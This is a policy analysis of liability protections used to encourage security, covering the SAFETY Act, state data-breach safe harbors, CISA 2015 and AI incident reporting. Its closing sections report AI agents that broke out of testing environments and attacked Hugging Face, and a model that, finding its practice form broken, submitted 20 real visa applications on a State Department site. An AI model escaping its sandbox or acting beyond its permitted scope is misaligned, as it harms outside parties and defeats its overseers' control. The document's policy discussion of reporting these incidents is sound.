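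A declaration would not have solved MGM's other problem, which was that CSC guarded the festival grounds but many of the victims' complaints concerned the hotel. Their lawyer, Robert Eglet, said MGM had ignored warning signs in the days before the attack, while the gunman was taking bags of weapons up to his suite. Robert Rabin, a tort scholar at Stanford, compared MGM to a ballpark drinks vendor who serves one customer 20 beers. If the customer drives home drunk and injures someone, it would be odd for the vendor to escape liability because the ballpark's guards had SAFETY Act approval. Even Brian Finch, a lawyer who had urged Congress to make more use of the Act, told the ABA Journal (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*) that MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle".

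The courts never settled these questions. MGM announced a settlement with substantially all of the victims on October 3, 2019, before the two sides began exchanging evidence. More than 4,400 people had made claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers, puts the total at up to $800 million, of which insurers would pay up to $751 million. No court appears to have ruled on the Act's protections since.

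A possible defense under the Act may have reduced the settlement, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell by how much. A company considering the program can see that a contractor's certificate did not save its customer from a very large settlement. It can also see that DHS had not decided whether the attack was terrorism more than nine months later, although victims had begun to sue within days.

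### FireEye and cybersecurity

In April 2015, DHS gave its first SAFETY Act certification to a purely cybersecurity product, though it had been approving cybersecurity products for some time. FireEye's product opened suspicious files inside a simulated computer to see whether they did anything harmful. Pillsbury, the law firm that handled the application, wrote that the award ended any doubt about whether the Act covered cybersecurity. The certification was set to expire on April 30, 2020, according to SC Media's *FireEye first cybersecurity firm awarded DHS SAFETY Act certification*.

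In December 2020 FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. They stole the tools it used to test its customers' defenses and, according to DW, mainly sought information about its government customers. An FBI official quoted by Fortune (2020) said early signs pointed to attackers as sophisticated as a nation state's. The hackers did not appear to have taken customer data.

The breach does not prove that DHS made a mistake. DHS had certified a product that FireEye sold to other companies, without reviewing how FireEye protected its own secrets, and the certification's listed term had ended seven months before the breach. Similarly, approval of a security tool, even one that an AI developer makes and sells, would show little about whether thieves could copy the developer's model weights. A useful approval would have to cover the developer's internal security, as the stadium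 approvals cover the stadium.

The word "terrorism" in the SAFETY Act causes more problems for cybersecurity than for stadiums. Finch told the 2015 hearing that officials avoid the term and had described recent attacks with phrases such as "cyber vandalism" and "security breach." Victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell who did it. Finch added that most eligible companies read the statute and assume it does not apply to attacks by ordinary hackers.

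Congress considered two ways to fix this. H.R. 3696, a cybersecurity bill of 2013–2014, would have added the terms "cyber incident" and "cybersecurity technologies" to the Act, so that the Secretary could trigger the protections without calling an attack terrorism. The House passed the bill by voice vote, but the Senate left that section out of the version that became law. According to Finch, a few senators had concerns and time ran out before anyone could resolve them. A 2015 draft from the House Homeland Security Committee would have protected sellers after a "qualifying cyber incident", defined by how much damage an attack did to the United States rather than by who was behind it.

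It is less clear why the 2015 draft went no further, but critics raised serious objections at the hearing. Andrea Matwyshyn, a law professor then visiting Princeton, argued that the Act was a poor fit for software. Companies were already on course to spend about $80 billion on digital security worldwide that year, so the market did not need help overcoming the fear of lawsuits. Approvals last for years, but security products can become outdated in months. She expected finance chiefs and company lawyers to overrule their engineers and buy an older approved product for its legal protection. Sellers facing a lower risk of lawsuits would also have less reason to fix flaws quickly or warn customers about them.

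Matwyshyn also doubted the quality of the review. She found that applicants seemed to supply most of the evidence about their own products. She could not tell from DHS's public materials whether the department examined the code or ran penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system. She proposed spending the program's money on tax incentives for small businesses that invest in security.

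Two Democrats on the committee had their own doubts. James Langevin pointed out that even good tools fail when people misuse them. The retailer Target's security software had flagged a malicious program before thieves stole card data from the company, but the alert got lost among many others. Langevin was unsure how limits on liability should work in such a case. Bennie Thompson worried that companies would grow complacent once they had liability protection, and that the money to expand the office would come out of other DHS activities.

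Finch replied that fear of lawsuits was itself keeping old products in use. A company that swaps a familiar antivirus program for a newer, less proven one may face a negligence claim if the new one fails, and an approval would make switching safer. He and Biagini also argued that DHS requires sellers to keep improving their products, and that each approval covers only the threats it names.

Both sides have a point, and which is right probably depends on the product. An approval could help a company that is afraid to try a promising new tool, but it could also keep an aging product on the market after better ones have appeared. Calls for change continued after 2015, and in 2017 the Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* urged DHS and Congress to do more for cybersecurity tools. Without such a change, protection after a cyberattack still depends on the Secretary's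 willingness to call the attack terrorism.

### Did the Act improve security?

No published study appears to have compared approved venues or products with similar unapproved ones, or measured security before and after an approval. Terrorist attacks on any given stadium are too rare for a count of them to show whether approval improves security, so researchers would need another measure, such as how often testers smuggle a dummy weapon past the guards.

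Jones and colleagues credit the program with improving anti-terrorism security and say that sports leagues raised their standards nationwide, but they give no measurements. Biagini is more specific, describing companies that come back better prepared. If his account is accurate, the prospect of approval leads some applicants to do tests and risk analyses they would otherwise have skipped. But Biagini earns a living from such applications, and some of what his clients lacked was paperwork. A training manual, for example, may make guards more consistent or only record what they already did.

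DHS's descriptions of approved programs suggest that the Act often protects security that companies already had or that the law already required. The technology that DHS reapproved in September 2026 for the Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky airport is largely the security program the airport has under Transportation Security Administration (TSA) rules. The program at One Bryant Park, a Manhattan office tower, draws on guidelines from fire codes and complies with a New York City law. DHS also has a *Block Designations* entry for cargo screening facilities, under which companies that TSA has already approved can apply for liability protection on a special form.

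The Act makes this likely by requiring applicants to show that their technology already works. Biagini noted that DHS can move faster when a product has a long record with federal or military customers. Applicants whose security was good before they applied therefore find it easiest to qualify.

The Act may still have helped in less direct ways. Because approvals expire, a stadium that wants to keep one has a reason to maintain its security program. Jones and colleagues say that some customers now require approved products, which would give even a confident seller a reason to seek a review. The NFL won protection for its standards and audits as well as for individual stadiums, which may have encouraged it to keep both up to date. These effects are plausible but cannot be separated from those of other pressures on stadium owners since 2001, such as insurers' demands, league rules and the fear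 of an attack.

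## Legal and regulatory relief for meeting a security standard

A stadium that wants SAFETY Act protection must satisfy DHS before any attack happens. In 2018 Ohio created a much simpler legal protection for companies that hold personal data. A company writes and follows a security program, without applying for approval or receiving a certificate. If thieves steal the data anyway, the company asks a court to reject the customers' claims because its program met a recognized standard. Other states have since adapted the idea. Two federal programs offer regulatory relief instead. Health regulators consider lighter penalties for companies with good security, and customs officers inspect fewer shipments from importers whose security they have checked.

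### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Ohio's law began with a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide that exposed millions of records. Regulators and state attorneys general, including Ohio's Mike DeWine, spent five years investigating. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) recounts that the question of what reasonable security required kept coming up in the settlement talks, and nobody could answer it. DeWine then brought together private-sector experts in law, policy and technology, who advised giving companies an economic reason to improve their security, since scaring them had not worked. The group could not get the bill to include relief from the attorney general's own enforcement actions, so the law affects only lawsuits.

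The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* is a five-section law covering businesses of any size that handle personal information, including nonprofits, banks and state universities. To qualify, a business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program of administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and locked server rooms. The program must be designed to keep the information confidential, guard against anticipated threats and prevent intrusions that could lead to identity theft.

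The appropriate scale of a security program depends on the company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of security tools and its resources. A dental practice can therefore qualify with a much smaller program than a bank would need.

Ohio's law lets a company choose whether its security program covers only personal information or restricted information as well. Personal information means a name together with an identifier such as a Social Security or bank account number. Restricted information is a broader category of unencrypted data that could identify someone and expose them to fraud. A company that protects only personal information still gets a defense, but only against claims about that information. Curtiss criticizes Utah for leaving restricted information out and praises Ohio for requiring companies to protect both, although Ohio's text makes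 the broader category optional.

The program must also "reasonably conform" to an outside framework, and there are three ways to do this:

- Any company can use one of six general frameworks, or a combination of them. Three come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Cybersecurity Framework. The others are the federal government's rules for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's list of controls and the international ISO 27000 standards.
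- A company that must already follow certain federal security laws, such as the health privacy law HIPAA or the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial firms, can use the whole of that law's requirements.
- A company that follows the payment card industry's security standard can use it together with one of the general frameworks.

The statute does not define "reasonably conforms" any further. According to Curtiss, the drafters spoke of conforming to a framework rather than complying with it because the frameworks are so general. NIST's framework, for example, lets companies choose their own methods. The law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) warned that conformity could be hard to prove because many of the listed frameworks have no standard certification process. Outside auditors do certify companies against one of the ISO standards, but Ohio does not require a certificate. The word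 "reasonably" thus brings back some of the uncertainty that DeWine's experts set out to remove, although a judge now has a named document to compare the company with.

When a publisher revises its framework, companies have one year to conform to the new version. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework in 2024, so a company still following the old version more than a year later risked losing its defense.

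A hospital or a bank can qualify for the defense with security that federal law already requires. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Affirmative defense*, an insurance licensee that meets the state's own data security rules has a similar defense. These companies have a new reason to obey the law but little reason to do more than it requires.

### Which claims the Ohio defense covers

The defense applies to tort claims, most obviously negligence, brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court and alleging that a lack of reasonable security controls led to a data breach. It does not cover breach of contract, as Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs note, so a customer can still sue a company that promised in a contract to protect her data.

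The Ohio defense also does not apply if the retailer with 200,000 customers is in Ohio and one of those customers sues it in Pennsylvania under Pennsylvania law. In a 2019 paper that Curtiss quotes, Dennis Hirsch, Brian Ray and Keir Lamont warned that both sides might therefore look for the most favorable court and spend more money arguing about which state's law applies.

The definition of a data breach narrows the protection further, because it requires that someone both access and acquire the data in a way that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. If criminals lock a hospital's computers without copying anything, the defense would probably not apply to a lawsuit by a patient whose surgery the hospital had to postpone. The defense also would not cover the theft of an AI developer's model weights, because they are not information about individuals.

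The company must prove every element of the defense. After a breach, the retailer would have to show the court its written program, evidence that its staff followed it, and an expert's comparison with the chosen framework. The customers can question the retailer's witnesses, demand its internal emails and argue that it ignored its own rules, so Curtiss overstates the defense in calling it "effective immunity" from civil suits.

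### How other states changed the offer

*Reducing Your Exposure* (April 2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell, sorts the state laws into affirmative defenses, limits on class actions and limits on damages. Nevada acted before Ohio. Since 2010 it has protected companies from damages over a breach if they follow the payment card standard or, if they do not take cards, encrypt the data they send or carry outside their systems. The protection does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or acted intentionally.

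| State and start date | Relief | Who qualifies | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, November 2018 | Defense to tort claims | Businesses with personal data | Written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework |
| Utah, May 2021 | Defense to any state-law claim over security, response or notification | Any person or organization | Similar program that the company reasonably follows |
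| Connecticut, October 2021 | No punitive damages in tort suits | Businesses with personal data | Written program that conforms to a listed framework |
| Iowa, July 2023 | Defense to tort claims | Businesses with personal data | Written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework |
| Tennessee, May 2024 | No liability in class actions | Private organizations | None |
| Texas, September 2025 | No punitive damages | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Program scaled to the number of employees |
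| Nebraska, September 2025 | No liability in class actions | Private organizations | None |
| Oklahoma, January 2026 | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under its breach notification law | Anyone with computerized personal data | "Reasonable safeguards" and proper notice of a breach |

Utah offers the most protection to a company that has a security program. Its defense extends to contract claims. It also extends to claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to tell customers about it, if the company's program covered those steps and the company followed it. But a company loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat, did not act on it within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Without this exception, a framework-based defense could protect a company that had an excellent written program but ignored a warning from its own engineers. The statute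 does not specify whether the customer or the company must prove what the company knew.

Connecticut gives companies much less protection than Ohio does, under stricter conditions. A company has six months to adopt a revised framework, compared with a year in Ohio, and it cannot scale its program to its resources. A compliant company is protected from punitive damages unless the breach resulted from gross negligence or from willful or wanton conduct. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for similar conduct, so the exception removes most of the protection. Curtiss doubts that such a limited benefit will persuade many companies to meet the standard.

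Texas also limits only punitive damages, which it calls exemplary damages, but the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) has no exception for gross negligence. A small company that was grossly negligent in one respect could therefore escape such damages by proving it had a qualifying program at the time of the breach. The requirements increase with company size. A business with fewer than 20 employees must meet "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must take moderate measures, including the most basic group of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and one with 100 to 249 must follow a full framework.

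The Texas law is untidily drafted. A separate clause requires every qualifying program to conform to a recognized framework, which would make the simpler requirements for small firms pointless if a court read it literally. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a firm with 15 employees can't be certain. The list of frameworks is also open-ended, since it includes "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry".

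Iowa tried to replace the vague question of scale with a formula. A program is large enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's maximum probable loss, which is the possible damage from a breach multiplied by its probability. For the retailer, a 5% yearly chance of a $20 million loss comes to $1 million, so it would have to spend that much each year to be sure of passing. But if it buys the $400,000 upgrade, the probability falls to 2% and the expected loss to $400,000, so a $400,000 program is enough. Curtiss points out this circularity. The company also makes the calculation itself, and Curtiss notes that one short of data could choose assumptions that keep the figure low. The formula measures only spending, so an expensive program that leaves the main database exposed could pass.

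Oklahoma's 2026 law has the opposite problem. It covers civil penalties, which Ohio's law does not, but its standard is "reasonable safeguards", with no framework to define them. A company still has to persuade someone that its security was reasonable, as it would in an ordinary negligence case. (Oklahoma has had a separate defense for hospitals since 2023, which requires them to conform to both HIPAA and a later federal law on electronic health records.)

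Tennessee and Nebraska shield private organizations from class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together, unless the case involves gross negligence or worse. Organizations don't need a security program to qualify, so this is liability protection but not a safe harbor. The protection is worth more than it may appear, because a customer who lost $100 will rarely pay a lawyer to sue alone. If a theft from a retailer costs 200,000 people $100 each, a ban on class actions removes nearly all the retailer's liability.

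### Why Florida's governor refused

In March 2024, Florida's legislature passed HB 473, a stronger bill than Ohio's, by 81 votes to 28 in the House and 32 to 8 in the Senate, according to the Florida Senate's bill history (2024). The bill would have freed a company from liability over a cybersecurity incident if it followed Florida's notification rules and its security program substantially matched current standards. Counties and cities would have had similar protection if they substantially followed the state's cybersecurity protocols and promptly reported serious incidents to the state and the local sheriff (Florida Senate, *Cybersecurity Incident Liability*, 2024).

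Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill on June 26, 2024. Radey Law's *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill* (2024) reproduces his reasons. He objected that companies would receive broad protection for only substantially complying with minimum standards, which "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data". He said this could make Floridians' data less secure and that consumers might have inadequate recourse after a breach. He encouraged supporters to work with the state's cybersecurity council on an alternative that would give companies some protection while keeping data as safe as possible.

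His main objection also applies to Ohio's law, because "substantially" is no clearer or weaker than "reasonably". Utah's exception for known threats reduces the problem somewhat, because a company that learns of a danger its framework doesn't cover must still act on it.

### Whether any company has won with the defense

No company appears to have won a case with one of these defenses. Curtiss (2026) describes Ohio's law as untested in court, though her source is a 2022 article. An annotated copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018) lists two related decisions from 2025, and the defense succeeded in neither.

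One of them concerned CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services, which held data on its clients' employees. A federal judge in Ohio dismissed several of the employees' claims over a cyberattack but let the negligence claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). The safe harbor is mainly meant to defeat negligence claims. At that early stage, a judge assumes that the employees' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean that CBIZ's security fell short of the standard. A company usually needs evidence to prove that it met a framework, so even one with a strong defense may face an expensive first year or two of litigation.

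In the other case, players sued the Ohio Lottery Commission over a December 2023 breach. They argued that the safe harbor, by giving a defense to organizations with reasonable security, implies a duty to have reasonable security. In the Ohio Court of Claims' *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), Judge David Cain rejected that argument because the statute expressly creates no right to sue. He dismissed the tort claims because the court had no authority to hear them against a state agency, and the contract claim because the lottery's privacy policy was not a contract. Neither ground depended on the quality of the lottery's security. The decision should reassure companies that a safe harbor will not itself give people grounds to sue them.

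Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored the Ohio law, has suggested that it works by discouraging people from suing. He may be right, since court records would not show lawsuits that were never filed. But class actions over data breaches have multiplied nationwide since the law passed, and nobody appears to have checked whether they rose more slowly in Ohio.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these state laws led more companies to adopt a framework or reduced the number of breaches. Curtiss cites Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the frameworks that the laws reward companies for adopting. Sager calls the approach promising and thinks legislatures will pass incentives more readily than regulations.

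The nearest evidence concerns a mandate, New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. *What Work?* found that these rules meaningfully reduced breaches, but cautioned that the result may not carry over to other settings. The study is quasi-experimental, meaning that it estimates a policy's effect without assigning companies to it at random. New York's regulator can penalize a company that breaks the rules before any breach occurs, so the finding offers little support for a voluntary standard that only a court would check. The effect of safe harbors would also be hard to measure. Even for laws requiring companies to tell customers about breaches, researchers who compared states before and after adoption disagree about whether breaches became less common.

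### Lighter penalties for health companies

Congress offered regulatory relief to health companies in Public Law 116-321, which President Trump signed in January 2021. HIPAA already requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to protect patient data, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine those that fail. Health companies complained that they faced severe penalties after successful attacks even when they had good security programs. Under the new law, HHS must consider whether a company had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months.

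The security practices that HHS must consider include NIST standards, as well as guidance that the health industry developed with the government under a 2015 law. A company that demonstrates these practices may receive a smaller fine, an earlier end to an audit or milder settlement terms, but HHS does not have to grant any of these. The requirement sets no fixed discount and does not let HHS raise a fine because a company lacked the practices.

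Unlike Ohio's defense, a lighter fine leaves patients free to sue, so it is less valuable to a hospital that worries more about class actions than about HHS. Curtiss therefore finds the federal protection weaker than the states' and proposes a national affirmative defense to replace the state laws.

The 12-month rule is a useful addition to a standard that regulators examine only after something has gone wrong. Texas requires only that a company had its program at the time of the breach, so a company that adopted one the previous week could in principle qualify. A hospital has to produce a full year of evidence, such as dated risk assessments, training records and logs of software updates, which is much harder to assemble in a hurry.

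This kind of relief is popular with the industry, but it has not made hospitals willing to accept stricter rules. In March 2024, after the attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare that eventually exposed the data of about 190 million people, the American Hospital Association told senators that it could not support mandatory cybersecurity requirements for hospitals. It argued that such rules would blame hospitals for the hackers' success.

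### Fewer inspections for importers

Under the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, US Customs and Border Protection inspects an importer's cargo less often if the importer agrees to secure its supply chain, for example by screening staff, sealing containers and checking its foreign suppliers. The program offers no legal protection. The agency started it in November 2001 out of concern that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container. The partnership began with seven large importers and grew to more than 10,000 members, including trucking companies, shipping lines, customs brokers and foreign manufacturers.

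The SAFE Port Act of 2006 sets out three tiers for importers:

- In Tier 1, CBP has reviewed and accepted the importer's written account of its security. The importer gets limited benefits, such as a modest reduction in the risk score that helps CBP decide which containers to inspect.
- In Tier 2, CBP has validated the account by visiting the importer's sites, including foreign ones where appropriate. The importer gets a larger reduction in inspections, and CBP moves its containers to the front of the line when it does inspect them.
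- In Tier 3, the importer's security exceeds the program's minimum standards. It gets the fewest inspections and the fastest release of its cargo.

The act requires CBP to validate a new member within a year of accepting it, where practicable, and to revalidate it at least every four years. CBP can withhold benefits from a member that falls short, and can suspend or expel one that gives false information. The member can appeal.

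Congress had reason to tie larger benefits to a visit, because in 2005 its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticized CBP for reducing inspections based on importers' paperwork before verifying most of it. Checking thousands of companies around the world then proved difficult. The GAO reported in 2017 that software problems had made it hard for CBP's staff to track which members were due for validation. It also found CBP's data on inspections and delays too unreliable to show whether members were getting the promised benefits. The number of members shows that many companies consider the offer worthwhile, or that their customers expect them to join, but it does not measure how much safer the containers are.

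### Checking before or after a breach

Checking a company's security program only after a breach costs the government almost nothing. Ohio has no office that reviews these programs, and a court examines one only if a customer sues and the company raises the defense. A retailer with a 2% yearly chance of a theft would go an average of 50 years before one, so if its program is poor, people outside the company may never find out. CBP can find a broken fence or an unscreened workforce before anyone exploits it and require the importer to fix the problem to keep its benefits.

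The timing also affects how much the reward is worth. Suppose the retailer buys the $400,000 upgrade, but a court would still wrongly find it negligent half the time. If the chance of a theft is 2% a year, and one theft in four would otherwise lead to a $20 million payment, the retailer's remaining expected liability is $50,000 a year. An Ohio-style defense that was certain to work would save it that amount, plus some legal fees. If the retailer thinks it has only an even chance of proving that it conformed, the expected saving drops to $25,000. The upgrade would already have saved it $260,000 a year in liability and repairs, but the safe harbor would fall far short of covering the rest of the cost.

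An importer can count on its reward much sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it brings in 5,000 containers a year, CBP inspects 3% of them, and each inspection costs $1,000 in fees and delay. Halving the inspections would save $75,000 a year, starting in the first year. The importer wouldn't need to suffer an attack, hire a lawyer or persuade a judge to get these savings, and it would start losing them right away if CBP suspended it.

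A court reviewing a breach has the advantage of being able to examine the company's security as it was on the day of the theft. CBP's validation of an importer, by contrast, may be almost four years old when someone tampers with a container, and the importer's guards, suppliers and managers may all have changed since then.

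## Legal protection for sharing threat information and reporting incidents

A company can also earn legal protection by telling others about an attack, regardless of how good its own security is. Suppose the retailer finds a thief's software on its servers. Sharing a description of that software could help many other companies block it, but the retailer would gain little and might be sued on several grounds.

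### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to remove those legal risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The law is often called CISA 2015, which invites confusion with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs the main government system for sharing under it.)

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that attackers use, a flaw in a program, a way to get past a password check or a description of what attackers stole. A defensive measure detects, blocks or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that rejects certain traffic. Measures that damage another party's computers do not qualify.

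A company may share either kind with any other company or with federal, state or local government for cybersecurity purposes. It must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. If the retailer shares the thief's software along with a list of its customers, it risks losing its protection.

A company that follows these rules receives several kinds of protection:

- For sharing or receiving the information, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against it. The Act gives the same protection to a company that monitors its own network, which might otherwise break wiretapping laws.
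- Companies that exchange the information, or help each other deal with a threat, do not violate antitrust law. They still cannot fix prices or divide up markets.
- Government agencies cannot use indicators shared with the federal government to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They can use them to inform new cybersecurity rules.
- The public cannot obtain the information under freedom of information laws, and a company that shares it does not give up legal privileges or trade secrets.

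A company that shares threat indicators with the federal government generally has to send them through the DHS system to qualify for the bar on lawsuits. If it sends them to the FBI first, it loses that bar but keeps the other protections.

The Act protects only the sharing, so customers can still sue the retailer for leaving the database exposed. A regulator can still investigate the breach and gather the same facts itself. It could also argue that security too poor to meet a legal requirement is not a "lawful" activity under the Act.

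### How many companies use the government's system

CISA's system, Automated Indicator Sharing, passes indicators between computers in a standard format. Many more organizations wanted to receive them than to send them. In June 2018, more than two years after the Act passed, Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing.

The DHS inspector general reviews the system every two years. The 2024 review found that participation had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. One cause was that a major federal contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. The legal protection stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the decline, but it was not enough to keep companies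 in the system.

These figures cover only one government system. Companies also exchange indicators directly or through industry groups, and the Act protects them when they do. Nobody appears to have counted these exchanges, which may be more numerous and more useful than those made through the government system.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has revived it only for short periods since then. The first lapse ended after about six weeks, when a funding law of November 12 restored the protections through January 30, 2026. They lapsed again for a few days before another funding law extended them to the end of September. A third measure moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

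The lapses are a rough test of the Act. If fear of lawsuits kept companies from sharing, they should have shared less while the protection was gone. No published figures appear to compare the periods, so the best available evidence is the impression of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

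Daniel's members had already built their systems and agreed on terms with each other, so they were the companies least likely to stop sharing. They also had good reason to expect a renewal, and the Act still protected whatever they had shared before it expired. A permanent repeal might have a larger effect. But the first lapse should still have frightened a company that shared only because of the protection, since nobody could be sure Congress would cover the gap. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have covered it retroactively.

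A dispute that has little to do with liability is holding up a long-term renewal. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, wants it to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry about the Biden administration's contacts with those companies, including CISA's work on disinformation. Peters says Paul is the obstacle. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the Act through 2035, but the bill had not reached the floor by October 2026.

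Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in that bill, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Only the House version contained the extension. In mid-November, the Act was still due to expire in December.

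An AI developer could already use the Act to warn competitors about attempts to steal its model weights, because the attackers' servers and methods are ordinary threat indicators. It is less clear that the Act covers distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The attacker may do this through a paid account without breaking into anything. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for threats like this one. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a separate antitrust exemption for organizations that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith.

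AI developers also have a newer kind of information to share, the flaws their models find in other companies' software. The White House has set up a clearinghouse for such flaws called Gold Eagle, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

### Mandatory reports

In 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, Congress decided that the government was not learning enough about serious attacks from voluntary sharing. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids, to report serious attacks. Operators must report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA had not issued the final rule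 in late September 2026, when *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described key details as uncertain.

The 2022 law also protects companies that submit the required reports. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report or use the report as evidence against it, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information obtained only from the report. If a company does not report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators. A company therefore gets better treatment for reporting than for waiting until CISA finds out. As in the 2015 Act, the protection does not cover the security failure that led to the incident.

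### The White House and AI developers

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

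Existing reporting laws did not reliably reveal these incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Anthropic disclosed another case in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

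The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of advisers on AI policy, responded by announcing that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", it warned, as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for reports. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. A group of advisers cannot fine anyone, so any penalty would have to come from an agency with its own legal powers.

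The task force took a softer line on November 12, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a recommendation that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report incidents, and treats it as a reversal of October's threat. Reuters reports that Michael spoke about national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and that the task force separately discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters does not mention the 12-month period.

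A newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives an account closer to that of Reuters. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarizes the newsletter, which says the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. The newsletter describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and says the task force also wanted to protect critical infrastructure operators from punitive action by agencies.

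Reuters and the newsletter are better evidence than Emergent, particularly since Emergent also gets the date of the meeting wrong. So the relief was probably meant for victims of AI-powered attacks, such as banks and power companies. An AI developer might qualify if thieves used AI to attack it, but probably not if its own model attacked someone else.

Even a company that qualifies would get less protection from the recommendation than the word "liability" suggests, because the agencies would have to act on it and it would not stop anyone from suing. The White House had reached a voluntary accord with six frontier AI developers in September, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, but the Treasury refused to exempt AI developers from liability.

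Developers therefore still had wide discretion over their reports. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that companies were deciding how, when and what to report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and wants reporting to be mandatory.

### Why a company would report itself

A company that discovers its own failure has to compare the cost of reporting it with the cost of keeping quiet. Suppose an AI developer learns that its model broke into another firm's computers. If the incident came to light, the developer would pay a $1 million fine and $5 million in damages. If the developer says nothing and has a 20% chance of being found out, its expected cost is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million.

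Now suppose a regulator offers to waive the fine for any company that reports, but publishes the reports. The other firm reads the report and sues, and the developer pays $5 million in damages, so it would do better to keep quiet. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, the developer still has a 20% chance of paying the damages, at an expected cost of $1 million, so reporting saves it $200,000. But confidentiality may also leave the victim unaware of the break-in.

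The value of the offer also depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance were only 2%, staying silent would cost $120,000 and reporting confidentially would cost $100,000. The $20,000 saved might not cover the legal fees for preparing the report.

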